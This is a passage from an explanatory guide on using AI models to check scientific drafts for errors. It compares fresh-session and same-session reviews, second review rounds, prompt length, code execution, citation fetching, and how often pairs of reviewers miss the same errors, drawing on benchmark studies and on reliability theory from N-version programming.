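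The fresh session's remaining lead comes from precision. It found slightly fewer planted errors than the same-session review, and largely the same ones, but a larger share of its objections were correct. Version 1 reported an 11-point advantage on critical errors (40% against 29%), but that figure includes the dropped run, so it is not good evidence that a fresh session catches more critical errors.

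Only the fresh session's lead over the second same-session pass remained significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons (p = 0.011). Even this comparison is uneven, because the model was instructed to focus on parts it had not raised before. It may therefore have left out errors it had already reported, which would lower the second pass's score. An author would read both same-session reviews, which together found 53 errors in the first run, close to the 56 that the fresh session found in its best run.

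The study has further weaknesses. It has one author, has not been peer reviewed, and covers only one model and Korean software texts, none of them scientific interpretations. The scoring program compared objections with descriptions in Korean, so it may have undercounted the fresh session's correct objections, many of which were in English.

Song also did not keep the raw output of these reviews or the prompts the reviewers actually received. According to Version 1, every review ran through a tool that starts with an empty context. If so, someone would have had to give the same-session reviewers the drafting conversation, and no surviving record shows what they saw.

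A more basic problem is that Song had the model insert the errors in separate sessions after it had written the pieces. The drafting conversations therefore contained none of the reasoning behind the errors, and that reasoning is the main thing a fresh session is supposed to remove. The experiment could easily have missed a benefit for natural errors, such as a misunderstanding of "control" that the drafter explained and defended for an hour.

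One anecdote does involve natural errors. Song had fresh sessions review the draft of *Cross-Context Review*. One found 15 errors, including two serious contradictions between the abstract and the tables. Another found that 7 of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names, which the earlier session had missed. Song ran no same-session review for comparison, and the published version still contained the false statement about all three runs.

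A fresh session is still worth using. It takes only a few minutes, and in this experiment it raised a lower proportion of false alarms than a review in the drafting conversation, without finding many fewer errors. But it is unlikely to find many more.

### What happens when a researcher asks for another review

Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested the effect of adding a second review, using the same 30 pieces and again Claude Opus 4.6. Every condition began with a fresh-session review. In three of them, a second reviewer, also in a new session, then read the piece. One second reviewer got only the piece, another also got questions prompted by the first review, and the third got the piece and those questions with answers from a session playing the author. Song pooled the objections from both rounds.

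| Review | Errors found, of 5 | False alarms | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh-session review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 52.9% | 37.6% |
| Second reviewer sees the questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 59.1% | 29.3% |
| Second reviewer sees questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 60.7% | 30.3% |
| Second reviewer sees only the piece | 3.10 | 9.70 | 62.0% | 26.3% |

The counts are averages per piece. The single fresh-session review has a higher F1 here than in the first experiment (37.6% against 28.6%) because Song changed the scoring program, partly to handle Korean word endings better. Only comparisons within the table are therefore meaningful.

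The second round with questions and answers raised false alarms by 62%, from 5.23 to 8.47. Detection also rose from 52.9% to 60.7% in the follow-up's figures, although Song's later paper on cross-model review says it did not improve. Song did not test whether the rise could be due to chance. The second round found at least one new error in half of the pieces, with about nine additional false alarms for every additional error.

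Song's explanation is that the first round finds the easy errors, which leaves the reviewer under pressure to find something new. For one piece of code, only one of the second round's seven new objections was right. The others included guesses about performance, style suggestions and hypothetical edge cases.

The last row of the table makes this explanation doubtful. The second reviewer in that row saw only the piece, so it had no reason to look for anything new, yet this condition produced the most false alarms. The second review added 4.47 false alarms to the total, slightly fewer than a single review normally raises. The simpler explanation is that each review produces its own set of false alarms, while many of the real errors they find are the same.

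The F1 scores also exaggerate the damage, because Song's precision formula penalizes repeated reports of the same real error. Without the repeats, about 34% of the objections are correct after one review and about 26% after the round with questions and answers. Precision still falls, but by less than the reported drop from 30% to 20%.

Song concludes that one round is best. That follows if the goal is to maximize F1, but an author may accept nine more false alarms to find an error that would do serious harm if missed.

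A second reviewer who sees the earlier discussion may criticize the answers in it instead of the piece. This happened in a pilot, where three of the four new objections in one case were about the answers. Song then told reviewers to treat the answers just as reference, but the average number of false alarms fell only from 11.4 to 10.5.

Song also tried three separate fresh-session reviews, keeping only the objections that appeared in at least two of them. This took three times the work of a single review and raised F1 only from 37.6% to 39.3%. Voting helps an author who has little time to check objections, but it doesn't suit one who is worried about missing something, because it discards every error that appears in only one review.

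So asking for a second review in the same conversation is a poor approach. A researcher who wants one should open another new conversation, provide the same material without the first review, and compare the two lists of objections.

### Whether a model favors its own writing

A model may also recognize its own draft in a fresh session. Song cites Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who reported in 2024 that language models recognize their own text and rate it above comparable text from other sources. This is an early finding from models that are now several generations old.

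*Cross-Context Review* argues that a new session solves the problem because the reviewer is not told that it wrote the text. It cites later work by Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), who found that models in a debate showed almost none of their usual bias when the answers were anonymous. But anonymity works only if the style does not reveal the author. If a model can recognize its own writing, as the 2024 study reports, it may still do so in a new session.

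It is also unclear how much this preference matters for finding errors. A model could score a text generously and still notice a wrong number in it. Song notes that the research on self-preference does not compare reviewers in the drafting conversation with reviewers in a new one. The reasonable precaution is not to mention who wrote the text when asking for the review.

### What to paste in and what to leave out

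The procedure below adapts Song's protocol for reviewing a scientific interpretation. Song's fresh-session reviewer received only the text and the instructions, but a reviewer of the seedling paragraph also needs the data.

1. **Start with an empty conversation.** Some chat services carry notes about a user from one conversation to the next, so turn that feature off. Don't continue or branch the drafting conversation.
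2. **Paste the passage as it will appear in print.** Remove the drafter's comments, such as a closing line in which it assures the user that it has checked every figure.
3. **Add the facts from the original records.** For the seedlings, this means a description of the experiment, the weights of all three groups, the pilot results with a clear label, and the text of the cited paper. Don't use the drafter's summary of the data, which may already omit the plain-water group.
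4. **Leave out the history and the hopes.** The drafting conversation, the drafter's explanation of its choices, earlier reviews and the researcher's preferred conclusion all stay behind. So does the original request. In Song's experiment the sub-agent, which saw the request, scored below the fresh session, although the difference was not significant. If the reviewer needs a fact from the request, such as the intended readership, state that fact separately.
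5. **Clean the folder if the reviewer can open files.** An AI agent that works in a project folder may find saved chats, the drafter's notes or an earlier review there. Copy the code, logs, data and result files to a new folder, including the runs that the draft does not mention.
6. **Ask a neutral question.** Song's instructions ask for factual errors, contradictions, problems in real use, passages that readers could misunderstand, and omissions. The reviewer has to give the location of each alleged error and the grounds for it. Avoid "confirm that this is correct", which suggests an answer.
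7. **Check each objection against the records before changing the text.** In Song's first experiment more than two-thirds of the fresh session's objections matched no planted error, and a drafter that receives the whole list with an instruction to fix everything may damage sentences that were right.

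## Choosing the reviewing model, its instructions and its tools

After opening a fresh session, a researcher still has to decide which model to use, what to tell it, and whether to let it run code or look up papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, by Íñigo Zubeldia and four colleagues, measures the effect of each decision. It also counts false alarms, which few earlier benchmarks did.

### Thirty papers, 357 errors and twelve reviewers

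Zubeldia's team took 15 astrophysics preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from a single day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from a single day in July. All were 20 pages or shorter and appeared after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorized them.

The team made four copies of each paper and left one unchanged. In each of the other three, a language model inserted a citation error, a numerical error, a mathematical error and a "general" error, such as a contradiction between the methods and the results. Each type of error was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so there were 357 errors in total.

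A subtle citation error might change a cited figure from 14.3% to 16.5%, while a blatant one reverses the cited paper's finding. Blatant general errors include sweeping generalizations, like the last sentence of the seedling paragraph, and subtle ones include typos.

Six of the twelve reviewers used a single model (OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) with either a very short or a very long prompt. Two more used Opus 4.7 with the same two prompts in Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can read files and run programs. Three were review tools that anyone can use. The last was Skepthical, the team's own system, which combines models from all three developers with fixed checking steps.

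Three judging models, one from each developer, decided by majority vote whether a review had identified each planted error. When the panel's verdict was uncertain, one judge reassessed the case with access to the full paper.

The false-alarm rates come from the clean copies. A model picked out each reviewer's definite objections, and other models and programs classified each as right, clearly false or unclear. The false-alarm rate is the share of these objections that were clearly false, so unclear objections lower it. The rate is much lower than in Song's experiments, partly because this scoring does not penalize a reviewer for finding natural errors.

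### The model

The short prompt told each model to write a report as a journal referee would. GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. In the machine learning papers, they found 63.9%, 43.9% and 11.1%, respectively. Most of the gap came from numerical and mathematical errors. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 found 80% of the numerical errors and 74% of the mathematical ones, while Gemini found 13% and 2%.

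GPT-5.5 also led in two other benchmarks, but not always by as much. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields and gave each model a single prompt asking for every issue it could find. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors and Claude Opus 4.7 found 54.3%. The gap may have been much smaller there because the prompt asked for a list of problems instead of a referee report, though the papers and errors also differed.

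All three models already have successors, so these rankings cannot be used to choose a model next year. Newer models also do not always find more errors. Of the 100 errors that Litvak planted in psychology papers, Claude Opus 4.8 found 52, while the older Opus 4.6 found 59 and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 found 60. Litvak warns against reading much into a gap of a few errors, but these results show no improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8. A high reasoning setting did not reliably help either. It raised the number of errors GPT-5.5 found from 66 to 71, but lowered the number GPT-5.4 found from 60 to 56.

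Specialized reviewing models did surprisingly badly. OpenReviewer-8B, a small open model trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences, found 1.7% of the errors in papers that were also from machine learning, so learning to write like a reviewer evidently does not teach a model to find errors. Another small open model, the PaperAudit-Bench detector, found 2.8% of the errors.

Small size alone may not explain this. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter reviewer that investigates a paper step by step and keeps a log. In a test on 115 papers, the reviewer found 27% of the errors, while an older review system running on a model about 50 times larger found 21%. Both figures are well below what the leading models found in other tests.

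Paying more does not guarantee a better review. In Litvak's test, the commercial service Refine.ink cost about $50 per paper and found 57 errors. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning found 71 for about 30 cents per paper.

### The instructions

The long prompt in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* contains nearly 6,000 words of Skepthical's operating instructions. The team also wrote a 471-word version to learn whether a reviewer needs that much detail. The short version lists four things to examine, with a brief example of each: citations, numbers, mathematics and logical consistency.

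| Reviewer and field | Detection: short prompt | Detection: 471 words | Detection: full prompt | False alarms: short prompt | False alarms: 471 words | False alarms: full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, astrophysics | 60.5% | 68.9% | 61.3% | 8.7% | 17.1% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, astrophysics | 36.7% | 52.5% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 19.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, astrophysics | 11.9% | 20.9% | 37.3% | 7.0% | 27.3% | 5.6% |
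| Claude Code, astrophysics | 28.8% | 53.1% | 61.0% | 7.4% | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5, machine learning | 63.9% | 76.1% | 81.1% | 9.2% | 21.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, machine learning | 43.9% | 65.9% | 72.2% | 5.9% | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, machine learning | 11.1% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 3.5% | 21.4% | 22.7% |
| Claude Code, machine learning | 34.4% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 7.4% | 12.0% | 6.8% |

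Naming the kinds of error produced most of the gain in detection. Inside Claude Code, it accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement on astrophysics and more than four-fifths on machine learning. The full prompt usually added a little more, and a lot more for Gemini on astrophysics. But GPT-5.5 did worse on astrophysics with the full prompt than with the 471-word prompt.

On astrophysics, the short checklist raised the false-alarm rate to between 17% and 27%, mostly through wrong objections to the mathematics, while the full prompt kept the rate below 6%. This is possibly because the full prompt explains how to check an equation as well as telling the reviewer to look for bad ones. That can't fully explain the difference, because on machine learning the single models had similar false-alarm rates with either version.

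The false-alarm rate can rise even when the number of false alarms falls. On machine learning, GPT-5.5 raised 12 false alarms with the short prompt and 9 with the full one. Its total objections fell by a larger proportion, from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9.2% to 13.0%.

Several of the full prompt's checks suit an interpretation well. For these checks, the reviewer compares named choices and repeated quantities across sections, looks for claims that go beyond the study's scope, and looks for "phantom evidence", meaning results that the text mentions but never shows. If the seedling draft said that preliminary tests had ruled out an effect of wet leaves, the reviewer should look for those tests in the draft.

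### One added sentence, and the trouble with figures

Even a single sentence in the instructions can help a weak reviewer. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, generated 9,900 reviews of 165 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. The reviewers were two open models that can read images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, both older than the models in Zubeldia's benchmark. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers and made sure each paper still contained the evidence against its errors.

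With an ordinary review prompt, the models found 12.1% of the errors. Alharbi then added instructions to check the abstract's numbers against the results and tables, compare claims about figures with the images, and confirm that each figure or table mentioned showed what the text claimed. Detection rose to 22.2%, but the models still missed most of the errors.

With the ordinary prompt, Qwen's detection fell from 11% to 6% when it received the figures as well as the text, and Pixtral's fell from 18% to 14%. Both models also gave the papers higher scores. With the checking instruction, Pixtral's detection was 25% with or without the figures, but Qwen's was still lower with them. Neither model could reliably use an image to confirm an error that only the image revealed. Half of the reviews that the models wrote without receiving the figures still described figures.

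Newer models may read images better, and the test covered only one conference. Pixtral was also the judge, so it graded its own reviews, although Alharbi checked 63 of its verdicts and agreed with 92% of them. For now, it makes sense to give a reviewer the numbers behind a figure whenever they exist. For example, a table of the weights of all three seedling groups is easier to check than a bar chart.

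Researchers can worry a little less that a famous laboratory's name will soften the review. When Alharbi gave the same papers prestigious affiliations, obscure ones or none, neither the scores nor the detection rates changed.

### Expected counts and limits on length

A reviewer's instructions should not include an expected number of errors. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to proofread 123 short essay passages, each with three to seven known errors. Yang sometimes told the model there were two more errors than the true number and sometimes two fewer. When the stated number rose by four, from the lower figure to the higher one, the number of errors reported by the GPT and Claude models rose by 3.3 to 3.7.

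Some of the extra errors were false. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one when Yang asked whether the text had any errors. When Yang said there were six, it repeated that one and added five false ones, including four supposed unwanted spaces. The stated number had little effect on the two Gemini models, but they reported too few errors under every prompt.

Telling the models only that the text contained errors had little effect, so the danger comes from telling them how many. Yang tested proofreading, not scientific review, but leaving the number out of a reviewer's instructions has no downside.

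Limiting the number of criticisms a reviewer can raise can leave errors unreported. The reviewer prompt in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study in which scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, allows between zero and five criticisms. It prioritizes factual correctness and prohibits speculation. These instructions suit experts who must check every criticism, but the limit is riskier for an author who wants to find errors.

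In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, two tools that report only their five to ten most important comments found few planted errors. One of them, Reviewer3, found 26.5%. The other, called coarse, found 20.7% when it ran on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while the same model found 31.0% when given a single plain prompt. *ProReviewer* shows one way errors get lost. In some of its failures, the reviewer had written the error in its log but left it out of the final review.

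It is better to ask the reviewer for every objection, ranked by importance, and to sort through them afterward. This leaves the author with more false alarms and trivial complaints to dismiss.

### Reviewing a long paper in pieces

A reviewer has more to keep track of in a full manuscript than in a single paragraph. OpenAIReview, an open-source system from the Chicago Human+AI Lab, reviews a paper one passage at a time. It compares each passage with its neighbors and with a running summary of the paper's definitions, assumptions and claims so far, and merges duplicate comments at the end.

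Nguyen and colleagues found that this raised GPT-5.5's detection from 59.8% to 71.6%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 31.0% to 55.8%. With GPT-5.5, detection of flaws in experimental design or analysis rose from 67% to 85%, and detection of false claims from 67% to 83%. Detection of small changes to equations stayed about the same (46% and 47%), perhaps because spotting most of them doesn't require knowing the rest of the paper.

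They conclude that the model matters more than the system around it, since GPT-5.5 with one prompt beat every smaller model inside OpenAIReview. Results with older models are less one-sided. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that an existing review system caught more contradictions when Claude Sonnet 4 replaced a GPT model. Moving Claude to a system that built its understanding of the paper in layers then brought a slightly larger gain. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), an account of a trial at the AI conference AAAI, likewise reports that a purpose-built system caught significantly more planted errors than the model on its own.

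### Running code

An agent that can run code can recalculate a percentage instead of estimating whether it looks right. Zubeldia and colleagues compared Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 with a single call to the same model, using the same full prompt for both. In astrophysics papers, the agent detected 91% of numerical errors, compared with 79% for the single call, and 71% of mathematical errors, compared with 55%. In machine learning papers, neither rate differed significantly. The machine learning papers were shorter, with a median of five displayed equations instead of twelve, so the agent had less to calculate.

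The agent also needed instructions to use its tools. With the full prompt, it wrote and ran 21 longer Python scripts while reviewing the astrophysics papers. With the short prompt, it wrote none and only read each paper and replied. Claude Code with the short prompt found fewer errors than the single call did, 28.8% against 36.7% in astrophysics and 34.4% against 43.9% in machine learning. Even with the full prompt, it did not use wolframscript, a program for symbolic mathematics that the prompt encouraged it to use.

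### Opening the cited papers

Claude Code could also fetch papers from the preprint server that hosted the test papers, but its logs from the astrophysics reviews show that it never fetched a cited paper, even with the full prompt. Skepthical fetches cited papers as a fixed step. Its citation module selects factual statements that depend on a reference, downloads the cited papers and gives each one to a model along with the statement that cites it. The model must decide from that paper alone whether the statement is supported.

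This made a large difference in astrophysics, where Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors and none of the other eleven reviewers found more than 26.7%. In machine learning, Skepthical found 53.3%, less than Claude Code with the full prompt, which found 60.0%, and two of the single models, which found 57.8% without opening anything.

Skepthical performed about the same in both fields, but the other reviewers did much better on the machine-learning papers than on the astrophysics papers. One reason is that the citation errors in the machine-learning papers were easier. Claude sorted the errors for the team and judged that someone who knew the field could reject 14 of the 45 machine-learning errors without opening the cited paper, compared with only four of the 45 in astrophysics.

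The models also seemed to know the machine-learning literature better than the astrophysics literature. With the full prompt, the three single models together found 47.4% of the citation errors in machine learning and 16.7% in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues calculated that the machine-learning figure would still have been 39.6% if both fields had had the same mix of errors, so machine learning's easier errors explain only about a quarter of the difference. The test papers were too new for the models to know, but the models may have known the papers cited in them.

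An author usually can't tell how reliable a model's memory of a particular paper is, and it is probably least reliable for obscure papers. The reviewer should therefore open every cited paper, or the author should paste in the text. Asking the reviewer to search may not be enough. *CiteAudit* (2026) reports that commercial models did not reliably run verifiable searches, even when explicitly instructed to look things up. An author who uses an agent can check its log to see which files it opened. In an ordinary chat, the author can ask for the exact supporting passage and search for it in the cited paper.

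### What a reviewer with fixed steps adds

Skepthical checks numbers in a similar way. Two models from different developers each list the numerical statements in a paper and quote the words around them. The system keeps only the statements on which both lists agree. Another model then reads each quotation without seeing the extracted number and reports which number is printed there. If the two numbers match, ordinary code does the arithmetic. A further model looks for numerical errors that these checks missed, and the system discards any of its findings whose quotation does not appear in the paper.

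Overall, Skepthical found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 76.7% in machine learning papers. GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt found a statistically indistinguishable 68.9% and 76.1%. Skepthical's advantage was mainly its lower false alarm rates, which were 2.8% and 4.0%, compared with 17.1% and 21.4% for GPT-5.5. Skepthical cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes per paper, while a single call with the full prompt cost an average of $0.55 and took about two minutes.

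Zubeldia's team also had Claude trace which parts of Skepthical's astrophysics reviews contained the detections. The numerical module identified 27 of the 36 numerical errors that the reviews caught, and the citation module identified 11 of the 21 citation errors. These modules mostly missed errors because they had never selected the faulty statement for checking. The mathematics module identified only 7 of 31 mathematical errors, and models reading the whole paper caught most of the others. A reviewer therefore needs a complete list of claims before it starts checking, and should also read the whole text.

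### How far to trust these scores

Mathematical objections were the least reliable. Among those from the leading systems, 30% were clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. Mathematical objections made up half of all false alarms in both fields. An author should ask for a calculation before changing an equation.

Those percentages depend on the judgment of Skepthical's own mathematics module, though. If the module misreads an equation, it could reject another reviewer's correct objection while agreeing with its own, so Skepthical's false-alarm rate may look lower than it is. The panel that judged general objections also disagreed often, and no human checked its decisions.

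The detection scores are more reliable. Since models may favor text from their own family, Zubeldia and colleagues compared the judge from a reviewer's own developer with the other two judges. On average, that judge credited the reviewer with slightly fewer detections than the others did, by 1.4 percentage points in astrophysics and 0.2 in machine learning. These results show no sign of favoritism, although the test could not detect a preference that all three judges shared.

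One of the researchers also judged 132 detection decisions for one astrophysics paper without seeing the panel's answers, and agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five cases, the panel credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the published rates may be a little high. The exact rankings are less certain. Leaving out the Google judge and counting tied votes as misses shrinks Skepthical's astrophysics lead over GPT-5.5 with the full prompt from 9.3 points to 2.6.

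The benchmark's fifteen short papers, all from one day, cannot represent a whole field. The larger problem for someone checking an interpretation is that the benchmark leaves out missing controls and doubtful interpretations, because they have no clear answer key. It covers errors like three of the four in the seedling paragraph, but not the missing plain-water group.

Omissions are hard for these systems to detect. Seven of the 100 errors Litvak introduced went unnoticed by every reviewer, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the details of preregistration (a public plan filed before a study) and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no reviewer asked about either.

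### An instruction sheet

These instructions are for a reviewer that can open files and run code. They come before the draft, the run records and the cited papers. No one has tested this exact wording, and the studies above do not show whether the sixth instruction, on missing information, helps.

> Check the attached draft for errors. It may contain several or none.
>
> 1. Before judging anything, list every number, citation, equation and conclusion in the draft.
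> 2. For each number, open the record of the experiment that the sentence describes. Recalculate percentages, totals and ratios with code.
> 3. For each citation, open the cited paper and copy the passage that supports or contradicts the sentence. If you cannot open it, write "not checked".
> 4. Test equations with code. If you suspect an error but cannot confirm it by calculation, label it "unconfirmed".
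> 5. Read the whole draft for contradictions, results that it mentions but does not show, and conclusions about cases that the study did not test.
> 6. List any comparison group, measurement or excluded data that the draft omits but a reader would need to know about.
> 7. Before raising an objection, check whether another part of the material resolves it.
> 8. Report every remaining objection, most serious first. For each one, quote the words in question and give your evidence.

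## Whether a second reviewer misses the same errors

Even the strongest reviewers in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* missed roughly one planted error in four, so an author may want a second review. A second review helps only if it finds errors the first reviewer missed. For example, a second reviewer who finds 60% of the errors adds nothing if the first reviewer found the same 60%.

### What two unrelated reviewers would find

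Suppose reviewer A finds a share rA of the errors and reviewer B finds a share rB. If B is equally likely to find an error whether or not A found it, the two are statistically independent, and the share that at least one of them finds is:

found by either = rA + rB − rA·rB

Subtracting the last term keeps errors that both found from counting twice.

Song's cross-model experiment shows how far real reviewers can depart from this formula. It used the same 30 Korean texts and 150 planted errors as the fresh-session experiment, but added reviewers from other developers. In the first run, a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 errors, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64, and 35 of these were the same. Neither reviewer saw the drafting conversation or the other's report. The numbers in parentheses are what independence would predict:

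| | GPT-5.4 found it | GPT-5.4 missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude found it | 35 (24) | 21 (32) | 56 |
| Claude missed it | 29 (40) | 65 (54) | 94 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

If the two reviewers missed errors independently, at least one of them would be expected to find 0.373 + 0.427 − 0.159 = 0.641 of the 150 errors, or about 96. Together they found 85, so both missed 65 errors rather than the expected 54.

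A correlation coefficient expresses this in one number, which is 0 for unrelated reviewers and 1 for reviewers who find exactly the same errors:

(35 × 65 − 21 × 29) / √(56 × 94 × 64 × 86) ≈ 0.31

The second row of the table matters most to an author. GPT-5.4 found 43% of all the errors but only 31% (29 of 94) of those Claude had missed. A second reviewer's overall detection rate therefore overstates the share of the first reviewer's missed errors that it will find.

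### Why reviewers miss the same errors without any contact

Two reviewers can work separately and still miss the same errors because some errors are harder to find than others. In the 1980s, software engineers worked out the mathematics of this problem for programs that fail on the same inputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives the basic model.

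Applied to reviews, the model gives each error its own miss probability, θ. An obvious wrong total might have a θ of 0.1, and a missing control group a θ of 0.9. Two reviewers of the same kind who work separately both miss a given error with probability θ × θ. Averaging over all the errors gives:

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average miss probability, and its square is the probability that two reviewers both miss an error if their misses are independent. Var(θ) measures how much the errors differ in difficulty. Because variance is never negative, two reviewers of the same kind share at least as many misses as they would under independence, and they share more whenever difficulty varies.

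Suppose two reviewers check a draft with 20 errors, and each has a 20% chance of missing each of the 10 easy ones and an 80% chance of missing each of the 10 hard ones. Each reviewer misses half the errors on average, so if their misses were independent across the 20 errors, we would expect both to miss the same 5 (20 × 0.5 × 0.5). But they both miss 0.4 easy errors on average (10 × 0.2 × 0.2) and 6.4 hard ones (10 × 0.8 × 0.8), for a total of 6.8.

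Differences of this size could account for Song's result. If each reviewer independently had a 33% chance of missing each error in one half of the 150 and an 87% chance of missing each error in the other half, two reviewers would both miss 65 errors on average. Other patterns would fit just as well, but some errors were clearly harder to find than others. Across all runs, Claude's fresh sessions found 48% of the factual errors but only 13% of the problems that would appear in real use. GPT-5.4 found 58% and 26%, respectively, when it also saw the original request.

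Reviewers of different kinds may find different errors hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. Each reviewer has its own miss probability for each error, and a covariance replaces the variance:

P(both miss) = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the errors that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Suppose A misses 20% of wrong numbers and 80% of omissions, while B misses 80% of wrong numbers and 20% of omissions. If the two types are equally common, each reviewer still misses half of all errors. But the chance that both miss a given error is only 16%, so out of 20 errors they both miss 3.2 on average, fewer than the 5 expected if their misses were independent.

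*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a negative covariance as unlikely in practice, but notes that Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case, because a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. If two kinds of reviewer are equally good on average and their miss probabilities vary equally, one reviewer of each kind will do at least as well on average as two of the same kind. This is not guaranteed if the second reviewer is weaker.

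### The classic test with independently written programs

The best-known test of the independence assumption examined N-version programming, in which several people write separate programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority result is accepted. The method depends on the programs failing on different inputs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They ran 27 programs, written by programmers at two universities, through a million tests each. According to a passage that Ganssle quotes on his blog about embedded software, they concluded that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, describe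 the programs as individually extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem their programmers solved. Some advocates of N-version programming still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating facts about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that the method has attracted new interest because language models make extra versions easier to produce. The experiment's lesson for reviews is that keeping reviewers apart prevents them from copying each other but does not make their misses independent.

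### A second review by the same model or by another

Song compared Claude with three outside reviewers: GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each outside reviewer checked every text three times with the original request and three times without it. Of these 540 reviews, 14 failed. No outside reviewer's F1 differed significantly from that of Claude's fresh session. GPT-5.4 scored about 32% with or without the request, Claude scored 28.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% with the request and 27.0% without it.

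The choice of model mattered more when Song combined two reviews:

| Two reviews, both without the original request | Errors found by at least one |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4, on 29 of the texts | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, on the same 29 texts | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

A Claude review paired with a GPT-5.4 review found 14 percentage points more of the errors than two Claude reviews did (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0, adjusted p = 0.006). The first Claude review found 56 errors. A second Claude review found 8 more, while GPT-5.4 found 29 more.

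But the improvement may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its difference from Claude. GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors in that run, while neither of Claude's other two runs found more than 37, so it would probably have added more than another Claude review even if it tended to miss similar errors. The best check is in the last two rows of the table, where the mixed pair led two GPT-5.4 reviews by only 4.1 points, with an interval of −2.1 to 10.3. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of using a different model from that of using a stronger one.

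Song also measured overlap, the number of errors that both reviews found divided by the number that at least one found (the Jaccard similarity). For the pair in the first table, this is 35 of 85, or 41%. On average, two reviews by the same model under the same conditions overlapped by 52% to 62%, while reviews by Claude and an outside model overlapped by 37% to 46%. Claude's fresh-session reviews overlapped with its reviews in the drafting conversation by 60%, as much as two reviews by the same model under the same conditions. Reviewing in a new conversation apparently did little to change which errors Claude found.

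Overlap is hard to interpret by itself because it rises with the detection rate. Two unrelated reviewers overlap by 11% if each finds 20% of the errors, and by 43% if each finds 60%. The lowest overlap in Song's comparison, 37%, is between Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Flash found only 20% to 24% of the errors. Flash's low detection rate may explain some of the apparent difference between the two models.

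When Song added a review by a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the number of errors found rose only from 85 to 87. Gemini's average detection rate was 29%, so a reviewer with that rate whose misses were independent of the other two models' would have found about 19 of the 65 remaining errors. Finding only two suggests that some errors were nearly impossible to find or to score. If the scoring program tended to reject correct objections to a particular error, every reviewer would appear to miss it. Song did not check the program's matches by hand.

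The first run also favored the mixed pair. Across the different combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%, so the table shows the best result for each. The gap was similar at both ends of the ranges, which is somewhat reassuring. Two other problems could have exaggerated the gap. Most of Claude's reviews in the first run were in English, which the program may have scored too low. GPT-5.4 also ran inside an agent that could read files, and Song has no record of which folder it could open, so it may have had access to the answer key, although its objections never mention it.

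A smaller test used 43 errors taken from the fact-checking site PolitiFact's analyses of 12 news articles. Over three reviews each, Claude found 56% and GPT-5.4 found 77%. Together they found 86%, slightly below the 90% expected if their misses were independent. These errors were not planted, but they weren't Claude's own mistakes either.

An outside reviewer also introduces its own misunderstandings. Song used a keyword search to attribute 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from outside models to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist.

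### Reviewers that work in different ways

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* has an appendix on which reviewers found the same errors in the astrophysics papers. Correlations between pairs of reviewers, measured with the same coefficient as in the calculation above, ranged from about 0.2 to 0.54.

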